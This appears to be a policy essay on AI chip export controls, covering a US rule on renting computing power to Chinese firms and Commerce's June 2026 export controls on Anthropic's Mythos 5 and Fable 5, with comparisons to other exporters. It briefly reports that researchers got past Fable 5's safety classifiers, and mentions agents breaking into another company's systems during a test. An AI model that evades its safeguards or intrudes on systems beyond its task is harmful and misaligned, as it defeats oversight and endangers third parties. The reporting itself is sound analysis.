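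The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and also restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 TPP each. On the estimate of 60,000 TPP for a GB300, the threshold is only 200 GB300s, or just under three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them.

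Some comparisons help to show how much computing that is:

- The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in its middle group of countries import more than twice as much each year without a licence.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. Its chips computed at about the same speed as H200s, so 760 H200s could do the same work in about five months.
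- Reaching 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's mark for a frontier model, would take 760 H200s more than ten years, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of the chips' peak speed.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing to train a useful model without anyone seeking a licence, but it can't train a leading one at a single site.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS tried to prevent operators from splitting up their capacity to stay below the threshold. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. If an operator has 500 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, all serving Chinese companies, each site is below the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined capacity is about 14 million TPP, which exceeds it. The firm expects industry to comment on the threshold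 and on how capacity is added up. It is unclear whether the shares of several Chinese customers count together, because *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies".

The control also seems to allow a Chinese company to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished model for customers. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in roughly the rule's first two weeks.

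BIS reviews applications for these licences case by case, rather than presuming refusal as it does for the most advanced chips going to China itself. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement. Online shops use this software to choose which products to display, and social media companies use it to choose videos. BIS reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI. The exemption is valuable to China's large shopping and video companies, which use many chips for recommendations and have customers worldwide.

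It is also the only part of the rule that depends on the kind of AI. Elsewhere, BIS looks at where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. Two Chinese companies could rent identical clusters in the same Thai building, and the operator would need a licence only for the one training a language model. BIS has thus accepted that an export control can distinguish between uses of AI by how dangerous they are.

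The exemption still isn't a safety condition, because nobody has to evaluate the recommender system and a French customer may train any model. A recommender that promotes self-harm to teenagers could qualify. But the exemption will work only if operators find out what their Chinese customers run, since the same chips can both rank videos and train a chatbot. An operator that can satisfy BIS that a cluster only recommends products could also tell BIS whether a customer is training a large general-purpose model, and could pass on a request for test results.

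### Five countries and a warning to governments

The same rule introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The exemption for buyers with a US parent depends on exporters filing monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

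An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian rival cannot. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, and American officials can supervise American companies more easily. The difference still gives American companies a commercial advantage, because customers in a hurry will go to the supplier that already has chips.

The warning may be the more serious part for the governments of these countries. BIS wrote that Commerce would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a downgrade in the export control system. Commerce could also put companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The import restrictions are unusual in that they would affect trade well beyond chips. A country whose officials failed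 to inspect a data centre could lose US sales of furniture or palm oil.

BIS has room to bargain because it did not define toleration. Singapore's response suggests that the pressure works. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that he did not want companies to use and abuse his country to get around American controls, and that Singapore would keep supporting their enforcement, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). He added that Singapore could not investigate everything that happened to chips after they moved on to other countries. An exporting country could use the same threats against a government that let its companies release untested models, but so far the United States has used them only over access to chips.

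### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows why officials had come to distrust data centres in the region. Nvidia accepted it as a customer in 2023, and it became one of Nvidia's largest clients in South-East Asia. In 2024, US officials began investigating whether it was passing restricted chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments cited in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

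The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times, citing intelligence sources, reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation). It also reported that she was suspected of spying for China and steering chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

The allegations remain unproven. Beijing has called the spying claim a smear. Megaspeed told the Associated Press, in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), that its business was lawful and that Huang had left in August 2025. Singapore's authorities questioned her and withheld her passport, but concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a crime. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. It did not state that any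 diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

BIS published the remote-access rule four days after the resignation, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. That description fits the rule's date better than its content, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described such a rule in August, with a version due to reach industry as early as September. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably sped up a text that already existed in some form. Without the earlier drafts, it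 is impossible to tell whether the scandal also made the text stricter.

The scandal may also explain who wrote the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, wrote the text together and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The day before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked on television whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export restrictions. His department also administers financial sanctions, and like them, the rule takes into account who owns a customer, directly or indirectly, and what the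 supplier knew.

The rule might have had different requirements if other people had written it. Officials responding to a smuggling scandal wanted to know where the chips were and who was using them. The Commerce Department also has specialists in testing AI models, at the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, but neither the press release nor the rule's introduction gives them a role.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the day the government listed Megaspeed. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump had phoned the board to argue for Huang's return. Tatlow's *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (2026) reports that the company has also created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security and export controls, advised by outside experts. Nvidia supplies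 nearly everyone else discussed here, but the committee's stated duties cover trade compliance and national security, not what customers build.

### Licences due by February 2027

BIS's summary of the November rule and the alerts from Morrison Foerster and Wiley describe no duty to evaluate a model, limit its capabilities or report a dangerous failure. The due diligence BIS requires of data centres, chip factories and exporters concerns who owns and controls their customers. On that evidence, the rule is entirely a security condition.

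BIS could still attach safety conditions to the licences themselves, because it decides applications case by case. Before the rule, a Chinese developer renting 5,000 H200s in Johor had no dealings with BIS. By 17 February 2027, the company renting out the chips must get a licence or end the lease. BIS could allow the lease to continue only if an independent evaluator tests any large model before the developer releases its weights. The developer would have a strong reason to agree, since Beijing discourages it from buying the same chips at home and Huawei cannot supply everyone.

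A testing condition would face two serious difficulties. A Chinese company might be unwilling, or forbidden by its own government, to show an unreleased model to an evaluator that Washington trusts. And if the terms are too demanding, the developer can move its training to China and use smuggled or Chinese-made chips, where no American licence applies. The second difficulty affects every condition in these licences, including the ones BIS is certain to impose. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He and other members of Congress who want stricter controls would prefer that BIS refuse the licences altogether. A refusal would deny the developer those chips, but BIS would then have no licence in which to require a test.

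## Export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The Commerce Department has obtained terms close to safety conditions at least once, though for AI models rather than chips. In June 2026 it used the Export Control Reform Act, the law under which it licenses chip exports, to restrict exports of two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and made promises about these and future models.

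### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

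Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic kept them up and argued its case.

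Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere or give it to any "foreign person", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details of the evidence.

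BIS calls this kind of notice an "is informed" letter and uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the text. The first is a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items at unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

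The departments that review ordinary licence applications had no formal part in this decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Access for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices therefore required a licence, just as it did for a customer in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

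### Partial release and withdrawal

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, this time to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who had been meeting officials. He had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

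Fable 5 stayed under export controls for four more days. The department released the version with fewer safeguards first because it knew exactly who would receive it. BIS usually thinks about chips the same way, and at this stage the case still seemed to be about who would hold the model.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. He warned in the letter that the department could impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

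### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick listed three commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the company's plans in more detail. The table matches each commitment with the plan that seems closest to it.

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Closest plan in Anthropic's announcement | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models | Investigate significant failures of the safeguards quickly, and let the government test the repairs | Safety |
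| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give government evaluators early access to test models and safeguards before a broad release | Safety, if the protocols require such tests |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Report significant patterns of misuse, and share threat intelligence before publishing it | Partly safety, partly security |

The first commitment belongs under safety, although it uses the phrase "security risks". Nobody had stolen the model's weights. Officials feared that Fable 5 would help its authorized users break into computers, and a duty to find and fix that kind of fault governs how a developer deploys its model.

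What the second commitment requires depends on unpublished protocols. If they require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, it would be the strongest safety condition in the American record, and it would cover models that Anthropic had not yet trained. It would require very little if the protocols only set out who contacts whom. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release their most capable models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. After the letter, however, Anthropic faced a penalty if it refused to cooperate.

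The term "malicious activity" raises the same problem as "incident" in the invented Malaysian licence. Anthropic would presumably report both a foreign intelligence officer using Mythos 5 under a false name, which is a security matter, and a criminal in Ohio using Fable 5 to write ransomware, which is a safety matter. But the plain meaning of the term would not cover a model that deceived its testers. Arguably, it also would not cover an accident like the one that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test that nobody had meant as an attack.

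None of the three conditions is commercial or strategic. The department that had demanded a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China is not reported to have asked Anthropic for money.

The most concrete change was a new classifier, which is not among the commitments. Anthropic worked with the government to train it during the talks, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

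Anthropic needed a licence, changed how its model behaves, and had a government evaluator check the result. That is very close to a safety condition, but it isn't certain that officials made the change a condition. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them to lift the restrictions. In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for "stipulated modifications" to a model and how it recorded them. They wanted Congress to write a public framework instead.

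Spencer Fane also notes that the June letter sets no test for when the controls would return, gives Anthropic no right to notice or appeal, and binds no other developer. Kessler seemed content with that. He told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

### Why the government acted

Officials said they had tried everything else first. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote that they had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". In the same article, a source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details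 in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

The fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis in earlier events. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These events reflect an ordinary worry about diversion, and they support the stated reason for the order better than Amazon's report does.

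Anthropic thought the alleged weakness was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration Anthropic had seen turned up a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited, and Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to end.

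An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That claim is about the model's full abilities and leaves open whether Amazon had reached them. The government could still argue that if outsiders found a small gap within two days, someone would soon find a larger one. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it would apply to any developer with a model that strong, and Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt almost every new release.

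Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four House members, two from each party, raised similar concerns in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. They asked what would lead Commerce to lift the controls and whether it had held every developer's models to the same standard.

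Some critics saw a political quarrel behind the export controls. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a "supply-chain risk". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that in late August a federal judge ruled that designation unlawful and wrote of "the empty invocation of national security". The ruling did not address Commerce's motives. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained more broadly that the requirements were always secret and always changing, and that in practice this makes them stricter for organisations the administration doesn't like (quoted in Kahn, *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, 2026).

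Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's case gives him some support, because the company limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June at the government's request, even though it had no comparable feud. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties. Most likely, officials were really worried about models this powerful, and a year of bad relations made them quicker to impose an order on Anthropic.

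What the controls imply for chip sales depends on the administration's motive. If it cares about what powerful models can do, it has a reason to make the same demands of foreign chip buyers. If it mainly wanted to discipline a company it distrusted, the precedent did not threaten G42, whose government it was about to reward with a more favorable export-control country group.

### Firmer legal ground for chips

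Most Fable 5 users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but never receive a copy of the model. BIS's old position was that cloud access, including access to software, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill to bring remote access under the law was still before Congress when Lutnick wrote his letter. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as odd that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from particular countries to stop every foreign national.

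Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less doubtful than some other lawyers, and judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. By the end of June, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued to have the order set aside.

A shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi is clearly an export, so it avoids the legal doubt about remote access. The department could therefore require model testing as a condition of a chip licence with a stronger legal basis than it had in June.

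BIS does not assess models itself, but the June case also shows that this need not stop it from attaching safety conditions to chip sales. Kessler told Congress that CAISI assesses models for the department, and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the controls ended. BIS could ask CAISI to read a chip buyer's evaluations.

Officials also described a safety measure in the usual terms of export control. Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. As far as the public record shows, the only changes since 12 June were a better classifier and a set of promises. Officials could justify safety conditions in a chip licence the same way, because a model that will help anyone attack a power grid will also help hostile intelligence services, even if no chips are diverted.

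### An American supplier and a foreign recipient

Anthropic trained its models, runs them and decides who may use them. It could build the classifier itself, and American prosecutors could charge it if it broke the order. One set of promises also covered every Claude customer in the world, without negotiations with their governments. But the customers themselves took on no duties, so a hospital in Riyadh that uses Fable 5 gets a more heavily guarded model without having to agree to any conditions.

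In a chip sale, these roles belong to different parties. Nvidia makes the processor, and the buyer decides what to train on it. If BIS wanted the June commitments from the Saudi company Humain, Nvidia could not add a classifier to a model that Humain has yet to build. BIS could make Nvidia put a testing clause in the sales contract, but Nvidia would then have to police a customer it hopes to keep. BIS could instead impose a licence condition on Humain, but Humain's staff and servers are largely beyond the reach of American courts. It could also ask the Saudi government for an assurance, but that would turn a technical question into a diplomatic one. Any of these routes could take far longer than the 18 days it took to settle terms with San Francisco-based Anthropic.

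American companies that run data centres abroad, as they will under the Qatar deal, are an intermediate case. The United States can bind them as easily as it bound Anthropic, and they control the machines. The June terms would fit almost unchanged if such a company served its own model from Doha, but if it rented the machines to a Qatari developer, it would have to bind the developer to them by contract.

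### Taking back a model and taking back a chip

Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 in less than five hours. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $965 billion, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could remain a concern for the sale. Lutnick's warning in the last letter was therefore serious, because he could repeat the order at any time.

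He has no such hold over a chip already running in Abu Dhabi, even if its owner breaks a promise about testing. A safety condition on chips therefore has to be in place before they ship, or the exporter has to send the order in stages and inspect between shipments.

A seller cannot take back chips it has exported, and a developer cannot take back model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled, once it has handed them over. But a data centre that rents out chips can cut off a customer about as fast as Anthropic did. If the rented-computing licences due by February 2027 include a safety condition, customers who break it could therefore lose access.

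Foreign governments noticed how quickly the models became unavailable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate quoted by Bracy, warned that a country relying on other countries' technology could be "unplugged overnight". *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two academics at the University of Surrey, concludes that the United States can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances. It advises smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and run models on infrastructure they control.

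The controls could either reduce or increase chip sales. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. But a government that follows the Surrey advice and runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs processors, and in 2026 it will mostly have to buy American ones. Such a government might well agree to test its models in exchange for 50,000 chips. It would be much less likely to accept chips that stop working unless Washington renews a key, the mechanism CNAS has proposed, because it is buying them to escape that kind of dependence.

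## Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China as exporters

A government that wants to depend less on Washington might hope for different terms from another exporter. Nvidia's chips depend on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and memory mostly from South Korea, while China sells its own AI chips. The best-known export terms of these four governments are meant to keep technology from rivals or win diplomatic concessions. The closest they come to a rule about safe use is a European Union law on surveillance equipment, which binds the Netherlands.

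### Taiwan's blacklist and its two-day chip curbs

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 the government put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, on the act's entity list, so Taiwanese companies need approval before shipping to them. The official purpose was "to combat arms proliferation and address other national security concerns" (Fortune, 2025). According to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025), the update added 601 names, bringing the total to 10,844, and mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries.

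This security condition made little difference. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that Taiwanese suppliers had already pulled back from the two companies and expected little effect. American rules had stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department also ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after a part it had made turned up in a Huawei processor.

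Three months later, Taiwan imposed an export restriction of its own. South Africa wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from Pretoria to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's trade regulator responded by requiring advance approval for most chips sold to South Africa (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move*, 2025). The measure covered 47 products, including parts as basic as diodes (O'Kane, *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls*, 2025). It amounted to a strategic condition, because Taiwan wanted South Africa to stop siding with China over Taiwan's status.

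Two days later the economics ministry suspended the restrictions on chip exports to South Africa. The foreign ministry linked the decision to a South African request for negotiations, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025). African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) reports another reason, a fear that political interference would undermine confidence in TSMC. In November 2025, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said export curbs were still "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

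South Africa is a small customer. If worry about TSMC's reputation helped end a dispute with it in two days, Taiwanese officials would be far more nervous about conditions that affected Nvidia's largest buyers.

### Dutch machines and Korean memory

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports under the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 also lets a member state control goods not on the EU's common list, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control some of ASML's less advanced machines, extended it to two older models in September 2024, and added certain measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

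The Dutch requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, and officials decide case by case. When the government first announced the policy, Trade Minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament it had three aims: to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable uses such as foreign weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve the country's technological lead. "Undesirable uses" could in principle include training a dangerous model, but the minister's examples were military.

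The two older models show how American jurisdiction works. In October 2023 Washington claimed control over their export to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. The Dutch government regained the decision by adopting much the same policy and requiring its own licence, which allowed ASML to apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

South Korea's companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. The country's Foreign Trade Act requires licences for strategic goods, but the best-documented limits on Korean HBM are American. Since December 2024 BIS has used its foreign direct product rule to require a licence for advanced HBM going to China, even from Korean factories. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that US rules bar a Korean manufacturer from selling HBM3e, one type of this memory, directly to a Chinese company,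 yet the same memory can reach China inside an H200. The US government collects 25% on the H200 sale.

Washington also has leverage over the manufacturers. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China that depend on American equipment. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced their standing permission to import it with one-year approvals. If Seoul attached terms to HBM sales that American chip companies disliked, it would have to consider that Washington might refuse the next renewal.

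### What Huawei asks of its customers

In July 2025 Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It could not spare the better 910C for export, so it offered remote access to a system in China, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). By June 2026 it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

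The best-documented offer is to Egypt, because details of the tender leaked in August 2026. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 of its new Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips for running them, and to finish the work in twelve months. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that the data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government. The published details cover quantities, chip types and the schedule, but include no limit on what Egypt may train or whom it may watch. Microsoft, by contrast, forbade G42 to use its chips for surveillance.

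The State Department responded to Huawei's bid by beginning to assemble a competing one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Days later Xi Jinping visited Cairo and agreed with President Sissi to "expand cooperation" on AI (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). An order of about 2,000 chips is small enough for Huawei to fill, so the American consortium could lose the contract if it forbade surveillance.

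In September Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chip for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The government regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with its discussions (Sizov, 2026, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report).

Foreign customers have also been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips since 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei advertises training that can continue for 40 days and recovery from a failure within ten minutes. The report mentions no conditions on use, but Huawei's contracts are private and may well contain the acceptable-use clauses common in cloud computing. Huawei is not promoting safety terms, and no one has reported that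 Beijing requires any.

The clearest restriction on Huawei's chips comes from the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules, because the chip was probably designed or made with American technology. Malaysia could therefore face an American penalty for buying Chinese chips from a Chinese company. Stan notes that no government has yet tested this claim by openly refusing to comply.

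### Rare earths and Beijing's safety proposals

China's government has shown with rare earths that it can impose strict conditions on exports. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them, which are used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China processes nearly all of the world's supply. Within weeks, carmakers were running short of magnets, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week.

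Beijing exchanged the licences for American concessions. After talks in London that June, it agreed to approve more shipments, and Washington lifted its recent limits on sales of chip-design software to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again was part of the same deal over magnets.

The rules that China announced on 9 October 2025 went further, requiring case-by-case review of rare earths destined for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. They also covered some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers some foreign-made chips. An exporter other than the United States had thus made a licence depend on what kind of AI the buyer was working on. This was a security condition, since it concerned military uses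 rather than unsafe models. China suspended the rules for a year in November as part of a truce with Washington, before they had much chance to operate.

Chinese law could allow a safety condition. The Export Control Law of 2020 requires the final user of a controlled item to promise not to change its stated use or pass it on without permission. If officials first put AI chips on the control list, they could add a promise to test models.

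China's diplomatic statements contain plenty of language that would support safety conditions on chip exports. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for systems to test and grade its risks. Its July 2025 action plan proposed shared approaches to testing and exchanging information about threats. Developers of chatbots for the Chinese public must also pass a security assessment before release. But that requirement applies to services offered inside China, so it would not cover a chatbot run on Ascend chips for users in Cairo.

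The same initiative helps explain why China leaves these ideas out of its sales. The initiative stresses each country's sovereignty and equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A Chinese demand to inspect Egyptian models would conflict with both positions. China's rare-earth licences already conflict with the second, which suggests that Beijing will set that position aside for its own trade and security interests, though it has not yet done so for AI safety.

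### The European rule on surveillance exports

The EU controls surveillance technology based partly on how the buyer is likely to use it. Under the dual-use regulation, listed products such as phone-interception systems and hacking software always need a licence. Article 5, added in 2021, extends the requirement to unlisted products if they are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" and may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

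Article 5 applies when the national authority tells an exporter that its product may be meant for such a use, in the wording quoted by the National Law Review, or when the exporter discovers the risk through its own checks. In the second case, the exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that earlier rules on unlisted goods dealt with weapons of mass destruction, arms embargoes and illegally exported military equipment. The article *Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation* describes the emphasis on human rights as a departure from the traditional logic of export control. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items*, calls cyber-surveillance one of the few areas where the EU controls exports that the United States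 does not.

Refusals are rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives these totals for surveillance products:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

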